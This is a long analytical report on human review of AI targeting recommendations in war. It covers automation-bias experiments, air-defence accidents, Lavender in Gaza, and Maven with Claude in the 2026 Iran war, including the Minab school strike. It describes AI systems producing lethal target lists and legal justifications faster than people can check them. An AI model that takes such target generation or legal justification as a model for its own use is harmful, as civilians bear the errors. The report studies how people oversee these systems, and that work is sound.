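But comparing two sources of information does not show how often participants would catch a wrong recommendation. Suppose they approved 60 per cent of strikes when the intelligence came from officers and 50 per cent when it came from the software. That would show aversion to the software if it were at least as reliable as the officers. If it were less reliable, the extra caution would be sensible, and perhaps still too little. If participants approved half of the software's recommendations regardless of the evidence, they would approve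 half of its wrong ones, despite trusting it less than they trusted people.

Participants in an experiment also lose nothing by refusing a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. A participant who is unsure about an imaginary strike may therefore refuse it to be safe. In a real unit whose commander wants more targets, refusing may be the riskier choice for an analyst's career.

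*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which participants received advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a human, also found doubts about machines. Many who heard from the robot questioned its grasp of morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. However, people who follow a machine too readily may not realise it, so their written accounts of themselves are weaker evidence than their decisions.

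### When people can see for themselves

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in Australia in which 81 trainee officers acted as gunners. Each sat at a screen, used a mouse to control a remote weapon, and had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The gunners were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

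Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software puts on a screen, some right and some wrong. Neither kind detectably changed whether the trainees shot when they should have. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they could see. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiments at greater length. It limits the finding to fairly simple situations where people trust their own senses.

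The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Its 81 participants judged 12 clips each, making 972 decisions, or about 324 each for right, wrong and missing labels if the clips were evenly divided. If trainees chose correctly 80 per cent of the time without labels and 75 per cent of the time with wrong ones, an experiment of this size would probably miss the difference, even though it would mean 50 extra mistakes per 1,000 decisions. The labels also only named objects, so a gunner who read "rifle" on the screen would still have to judge what the stranger meant to do with it.

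*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a very different result. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation that left them unsure. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. Random disagreement contains no information about the target, so following it could not have made them more accurate.

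Trust did not depend on whether the robot was physically present or shown on a screen. In the second experiment, participants trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one. A chatty assistant with a human voice might therefore make soldiers slightly more willing to accept its errors.

The Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera, while Holbrook and colleagues had deliberately made the targets hard to identify. People seem to rely more on a machine when their own evidence is poor. An analyst who receives a suspect's name and an assessment from software such as Lavender can't check them by looking at the person, and so is more like Holbrook's participants than a gunner watching a man with a rifle.

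Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because the Israeli participants could not see their targets either, and they trusted the software less than they trusted human officers.

### Why the results differ

The experiments also differ in when the machine's advice arrives.

| Study | Decision | When the AI's advice came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Is this aircraft friendly or hostile? | After the person's first answer | Cadets adopted wrong advice about 8% of the time, civilians about 18% |
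| *Black Box Warfare* | Should we approve this strike? | Before the decision, as its basis | Fewer approvals than with human intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | Should I shoot this person? | On the screen during the decision | No detectable effect |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Is this a combatant or a civilian? | After the person's first answer | People reversed their judgements when the robot disagreed |

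Someone who answers before seeing the algorithm's recommendation has an opinion to defend. Kahn and colleagues concede that people who kept their first answer may simply have been confident in it, without distrusting the algorithm. Software that nominates targets gives its answer first, so the analyst may never form an independent opinion. The aircraft test is therefore probably better evidence about software that offers a second opinion than about software that draws up a target list. But timing alone does not explain the results, since Holbrook's participants also answered first and still changed their minds.

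The system's accuracy may matter more. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly buy such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row will find it hard to check the next one for errors.

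Better software can therefore weaken the human check. The careful analyst catches half of the 100 errors and approves the other 50. If engineers halve the software's errors to 50, but the analyst relaxes and catches none, the army still attacks 50 wrong targets. If engineers cut the errors to ten, the army attacks at most ten wrong targets, which is an improvement even with no human check. But a lawyer who approved the system because analysts would catch half its errors would have relied on a safeguard that no longer existed.

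Frequent updates make matters worse. After a few months, analysts may learn that their software confuses buses with troop carriers, and start double-checking buses. Engineers then retrain the software, and the new version recognises buses but confuses farm lorries with rocket launchers, while the analysts are still double-checking buses. They may need time with each version to learn where it fails, and weekly updates do not give them that time. None of these experiments seems to have tested the effect of frequent updates, although this is where fast fielding would put the most strain on human checks.

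Aversion to AI recommendations also depended on the stakes, and in the Israeli experiments it was greatest when a strike would have harmed many civilians. That is reassuring, because wrongly approving those strikes does the most damage. But it also suggests that analysts may be less wary when the software forecasts little civilian harm. If that forecast is too low, they will not get the warning that would have made them careful.

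### What a short test leaves out

Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the aircraft survey, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of film, whereas an analyst in a war may work 12-hour shifts for months. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists analyst fatigue, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and automation bias as likely reasons for hurried checks. None of these experiments appears to have included fatigue, prolonged use, target quotas or a commander who wants faster approvals.

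A quota can increase the number of wrong approvals even if the analyst has no bias towards machines. The careful analyst approves 860 of the 1,000 recommendations, including 50 wrong ones, and rejects 140, of which 50 are wrong. If a commander demands 900 approvals, the analyst has to approve 40 of the rejected targets. If those 40 are chosen at random, about 14 will be wrong, which raises the number of wrong approvals from 50 to about 64.

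Some researchers think such pressures matter more than psychology. An article published by Georgia Tech (2026) argues that whether decision-support systems succeed in war depends more on organisations than on technology, and that permissive Israeli rules of engagement probably did more than automation bias to cause civilian deaths in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that senior officers are at fault if they tell soldiers, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this on teams in a laboratory.

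These arguments limit what the Israeli and American results can show. If individual soldiers are sceptical in an experiment, that shows how they behave when they are free to reject an AI recommendation. The same soldiers may approve nearly every recommendation if their unit treats each refusal as a delay.

Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Even someone who distrusts the software's recommendations could miss a school that it failed to flag.

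People may also keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people accepted too much of a biased AI system's advice. In the third, their errors stayed high after the researchers took the system away, and its bias also affected how they classified ambiguous cases. They seem to have learned the system's mistaken rule for sorting cases and kept applying it. If this holds for targeting, going back to an earlier version of the software, which soldiers can do in minutes, will not by itself restore the judgement of analysts who worked with the faulty one, and they may need retraining.

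Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets AI can find than about deference. In his example, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often left such targets alone because they lacked the capacity to find or strike them all. He and Yuval Shany argue that targeting software removes this practical limit, even if every strike is lawful. One remedy they explore is to presume that a strike planned with such software is unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical and does not come from the experiments.

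More recommendations also mean more errors. At 50 a day, the software would make 18,250 recommendations a year. If nine in ten were right and a careful analyst caught half of the errors, the army would still approve about 900 wrong targets a year. The human team could approve at most 100, even if it were wrong every time.

### What helps people catch errors

When the Israeli researchers had the system give participants more detail about the basis for its recommendation, the difference between software and human intelligence shrank, according to the abstract, or disappeared, according to Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, the explanations also encouraged participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

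Reducing aversion to AI advice helps only if people get better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. After reading explanations, a careful analyst accepts 95 per cent of the right ones instead of 90, and 70 per cent of the wrong ones instead of 50. The army then attacks 45 more right targets and 20 more wrong ones. An experimenter who looked only at total approvals would see that aversion had fallen and might call the explanations a success.

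Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that this could happen when explanations were too simple or took too much effort to follow, especially among people who knew little about AI. The review found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. A message saying that the software marked a house because of "suspicious phone activity" may sound convincing but gives the analyst nothing to check. Giving the analyst the call records and time to read them would be more useful.

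Independent checking takes time, which conflicts with the demand for speed. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each recommendation can check 72 in a 12-hour shift without breaks. If the software produces 500 a day, the unit needs seven analysts, or it has to check only some of them.

Many governments hope training will help, and the American-led political declaration on military AI calls for it. The cadets' results are encouraging, but they come from comparing two groups that differed in many ways besides training. A better test would divide soldiers at random and train one half to look for the software's known faults. It would measure both kinds of error in both halves after the training and again some months later, when the effect may have worn off.

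Armed forces could also measure how well analysts catch false recommendations in service. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of guns into X-rays of passengers' bags. A targeting unit could show its analysts known false recommendations during exercises, or on live systems if something reliably removed them before anyone could act on them. With 100 false recommendations and 100 true ones, an army could roughly estimate how often a given group of analysts, using a given version of the software, accepts false recommendations and rejects true ones. The reviewers could then compare the results with what they had assumed when they approved the system, and repeat the test after each major update or whenever a commander raised the daily number of targets.

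## What recent wars show about human checks on AI targeting

The evidence from real operations is patchy. Researchers who run an experiment know which recommendations are wrong because they wrote them, but an army at war may not learn that a target was wrong until someone inspects the site after the strike, and it can then decide how much to publish. Still, the evidence from war includes much that the experiments left out, such as tired analysts, commanders who want more targets and an enemy who may be about to attack.

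### Two accidents with air-defence systems

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, and they shot the aircraft down. Ten days later, Patriot software classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and soldiers shot that aircraft down too.

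The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile defense system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. Even if the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

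Over-reliance only partly explains these shootdowns, though they are usually cited as examples of it. The British inquiry also found that the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had not covered false alarms. Even a more sceptical crew would have had only a minute to find a reason for doubt.

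On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted the crew's reading of its data.

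The crew unknowingly overrode the data. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a smaller display and report it aloud. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and it fired on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off.

A rule that operators should trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it could only have done harm aboard the Vincennes. The crew that shot down the Tornado and the crew of the Vincennes were both short of time and expecting an attack, and both mistook an aircraft that posed no threat for an enemy.

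### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israeli forces reportedly used Gospel to pick out buildings and Lavender to pick out people. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, using clues such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant. The army then chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect.

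The article is also the source of three figures that now appear in most discussions of military AI:

- Lavender listed as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.
- An officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.
- The army had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

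If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not a count of people killed by mistake. The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own routine, and nobody has published records that would show the average.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account is specific and comes from several people, but all were anonymous. Without the army's records, outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

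If the officers are right, their check could catch hardly any of Lavender's errors. An analyst who only confirms that the target is a man will notice if the software has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a male teacher who belongs to no armed group. The officers also said that the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone, so an officer who approved a target in 20 seconds was doing what his superiors allowed. A policy that lets analysts skip this review has the same effect as automation bias, even when the analyst is sceptical of the software.

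The rules on civilian deaths probably mattered more than either, because they allowed a strike to kill a militant's neighbours even when the software had identified him correctly and the analyst had checked carefully. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had rarely been able to risk more than five. The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had kept to the law.

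Commanders also chose Lavender's threshold, the score at which a person was listed. Lowering it would add names, and probably errors, without any change to the software. One officer told Abraham that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to list police and civil defence workers. A lawyer who reviewed Lavender at one threshold would therefore have learned little about its error rate at another.

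### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned their strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. It classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was trying to remove after its dispute with Anthropic. Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

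A lawyer who receives a finished argument for a strike is much like an analyst who sees the software's answer before forming an opinion. The lawyer can more easily check what the argument contains than notice what it omits. No published study appears to have measured how often military lawyers reject such arguments.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 14 May the total was "upwards of 13,000", according to the *Written Statement for the Record* by Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command until 2025, said the command had built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets every 24 hours "with the capacity to do even more", Lyngaas reported.

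Officials give several figures for the time saved, which seem to describe different steps. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that coordinating targets in Central Command's region now took hours instead of weeks. In a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike said that much of the work of preparing target lists had shrunk from hours to several minutes. Spending less time copying data between screens does no harm to civilians, but spending less time examining photographs might. In his statement, Stanley did not separate the two, give an error rate or mention Minab.

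American leaders all insist that people decide:

- President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026).
- Vice President J.D. Vance said that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, as reported in Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*.
- Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large volumes of information while humans kept the final authority, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

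These assurances may well be true, but an officer who approved every target after 20 seconds would also satisfy them. They also concern only the last step in targeting. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the agency that analyses satellite imagery for the Pentagon, said in March that Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June, according to an article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. If that has happened, the officer who acts on such intelligence may be the first person to look at it.

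### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The estimated death toll has changed as families and officials have identified the victims.

| Date | Source | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | A panel of UN experts, citing other reports | More than 160 children |
| March | Iranian state media and officials | 168 people |
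| 9 April | Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 students, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus |
| 8 October | Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths | At least 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger |

TimesLIVE (2026) reported the UN panel's figure, and Airwars (2026) quotes the others. Some sources, including Lyngaas, give 168 as the number of children killed, but the prosecutor described it as an earlier total for everyone killed. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain why the early totals were too high. Airwars' figure is the strongest because Airwars matched 157 names to sources that anyone can examine.

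The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. That database continued to list the site as a military facility.

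The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the fullest account comes from officials who described it anonymously to Bloomberg. In the Los Angeles Times version of that report, they blame a series of smaller failures instead of one disastrous decision:

1. Somebody entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
2. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to settle the list.
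3. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. The officials could not say why the staff had expected this.
4. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team to one person, and planners had not involved the group.

It is unclear whether a civilian-harm specialist would have noticed the school. Reviews by these specialists had become routine but were not compulsory. They included mapping the civilians near a target, so someone would probably have looked at a recent picture.

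Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides could be right if Maven had no check for stale records, because the software would then have worked as designed while the staff relied on a safeguard that did not exist. A reviewer could have prevented that misunderstanding before the war by listing what Maven does not check and making sure every user knew.

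The evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. The officials say that Maven recommended the site, but Maven contains ordinary database software as well as trained models, and they have not said which part put the site on the list. There is also no public evidence that Claude ranked it. Military Times reported that former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had supplied the stale data. But people also trusted software to catch stale data, so human responsibility for the record does not rule out fault in how they used Maven. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that on 23 October the inquiry was still unpublished and AI's part in the strike unresolved. The retired general David Petraeus said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision, which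 could be true whether or not AI had recommended the site.

Military Times also reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60 per cent of the time. That figure is probably irrelevant here, because the missiles flew to the coordinates of a building and nobody needed software to recognise it from the air. It is worrying for a drone looking for camouflaged tanks.

In September a UN fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike the same day, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The other strike killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that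 this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

The Pentagon delayed an intelligence review related to the Iran school strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Five months after the strike, it had neither accepted responsibility nor released any findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026).

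Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. An analyst had noticed the fault at Minab seven years before the war, so combat was not needed to reveal it, although advocates of faster fielding could cite the new function as an example of a system that improves through use. Staff now have a reason to expect warnings from Maven, so testers should measure how many stale records the function misses, for example by giving it 100 old files on sites that have since changed.

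### How many minutes each target gets

On 16 September 2026, the day before the UN mission's findings became public, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The commission is a bipartisan House of Representatives body that can hold hearings but cannot act on bills. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to guarantee human control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two other policy organisations and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). No one from Central Command or Palantir testified, so the hearing could hardly establish what had happened at Minab. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials about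 possible AI-assisted errors (Briseño, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*, 2026).

The average time available to review each target shows why approval may not amount to control. It equals the number of reviewers times the minutes each works, divided by the number of targets. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked targets for the Iran war. The article reposted by SoylentNews mentions an Army corps that used about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war, so the table uses 20 as a reasonable figure and assumes that many reviewers are on duty around the clock.

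| Targets | Time for review | Minutes per target, 20 reviewers (assumed) | Minutes per target, 100 reviewers (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, as on the first day in Iran | 24 hours | 29 | 144 |
| 1,000, reviewed before the war | 5 days (assumed) | 144 | 720 |
| 1,000, Maven's reported capacity | 1 hour | 1.2 | 6 |

If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer, a lawyer and a commander each had to examine a target separately, 29 minutes would give them less than six minutes each. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject. If they turned down one in five, they would have to examine 1,250 targets to approve 1,000, and the average time per target would fall from 29 minutes to 23.

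The first row probably overstates the hurry on 28 February, because planners chose many of that day's targets before the war. It applies better to the following days, when staff had to find new targets while aircraft were flying. The last row describes what the software can produce rather than what commanders used, but it shows how easily software can produce recommendations faster than people can check them.

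Lack of time only partly explains what happened at Minab. Spending 15 minutes comparing each of the 1,000 first-day targets with a recent satellite image would have taken 250 hours, or twelve and a half hours each for 20 people. Whoever checked the Minab target would have had a good chance of seeing the football pitch.

The Gaza figures support the same conclusion. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check all 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour days. At ten minutes each, 20 analysts would have needed about 26. That would have been a serious delay for an army responding to a massacre, but it was feasible. If the officer's account is typical, commanders could have allowed much longer checks by accepting a slower campaign or assigning more people.

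### Four explanations for a bad strike

When a strike kills the wrong people, the operator may have deferred to the software, had no time to check it, followed rules that permitted the strike, or worked from stale data. These causes need different remedies. Training might reduce deference, and more staff would give operators more time, but neither would help if the rules allowed 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. Investigators need records to determine which causes were involved.

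| Explanation | What would support it | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator deferred | The operator had time and contrary evidence, but approved anyway | What the operator opened, and for how long; approvals of advice from software and from people |
| The operator had no time | Operators catch fewer errors when the queue is longer | The time each target arrived and the time someone approved it; staff rosters |
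| The rules permitted it | The operator expected the civilian deaths, and they were within the limit | The rules in force that day; the estimate of civilian harm; the name of the approving officer |
| The data were stale | The file was wrong before the software used it | The date, source and editing history of each entry |

The software would have to produce most of these records, because staff cannot reconstruct them from memory. An operator who approved 80 targets in a shift will not remember which targets' photographs he opened.

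Investigators can misread even complete records if they look only at the bad strike. Suppose an operator approved it after 30 seconds. He might have deferred to the AI or been rushed. If he also took 30 seconds per target on quiet nights, when nothing else was waiting, haste is a poor explanation. If he took ten minutes on quiet nights and rejected many more bad targets, a longer queue is probably to blame. Investigators therefore need the records of ordinary days, including the strikes that operators refused.

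More than one explanation can be true of the same strike. At Minab, the record was stale, some staff relied on Maven to warn them, and the officials say time was short. That reliance on Maven would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure, so we can learn little about a case like this from the cadets' fairly reassuring results. The rules contributed in a smaller way, by leaving the civilian-harm review optional.

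A correct database entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike on the school. More time would have prevented it only if someone had used the time to look at new images. In Gaza, by contrast, a perfect database would not have prevented a strike whose planners knew that 15 civilians would die and had permission to kill them.

Legal judgments also depend on these records. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into Minab would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. A commander who ignored a warning about old data would be in a very different legal position from one whose screen showed no date.

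The House of Representatives has voted for a partial remedy. Its defence authorisation bill, passed on 22 July, includes a programme for reporting failures and weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI, including problems in how people and machines work together, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026). But staff can report only the failures they notice. If the missiles had hit an empty warehouse that Maven listed as a barracks, perhaps nobody would have reported anything, even though the same kind of outdated record could have caused that strike and the real one.

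### When every target is lawful

All four explanations assume that something went wrong, but Shereshevsky worries about strikes that involve no automation bias or violation of the law. If armies held back partly because they could not find enough lawful targets, software that finds targets faster can raise the death toll.

The proportionality rule applies to each attack separately. Suppose each strike is lawful and planners expect it to kill two civilians. An army that strikes 100 targets a year will kill about 200 civilians. If software finds 50 targets a day and the army strikes them all, it will kill about 36,500 civilians a year, even if a lawyer reviews every strike perfectly, because the lawyer would have no ground for stopping any of them.

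Commanders' accounts support the premise that finding targets used to limit the number of strikes. Kurilla said that the pace of operations in Afghanistan depended partly on how quickly staff could gather and analyse data. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, told the Israeli newspaper Ynet in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war its software produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked.

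It is less certain that the extra targets cause extra deaths. Armies destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without such software, and a government determined to inflict heavy damage may be able to do so with slower methods. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner. Shereshevsky leaves open whether Gaza would have suffered much less without decision-support systems, and thinks the argument applies most strongly where the two sides hate each other, because little else restrains them.

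Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany consider both a fixed ceiling on civilian harm and a rule allowing software-assisted strikes that endanger civilians only against high-value targets. The second rule would prohibit killing a family to reach one junior fighter. But states would have to agree on which targets are valuable enough, and Shereshevsky concedes that a stricter rule could give a defending force more reason to hide its soldiers among civilians.
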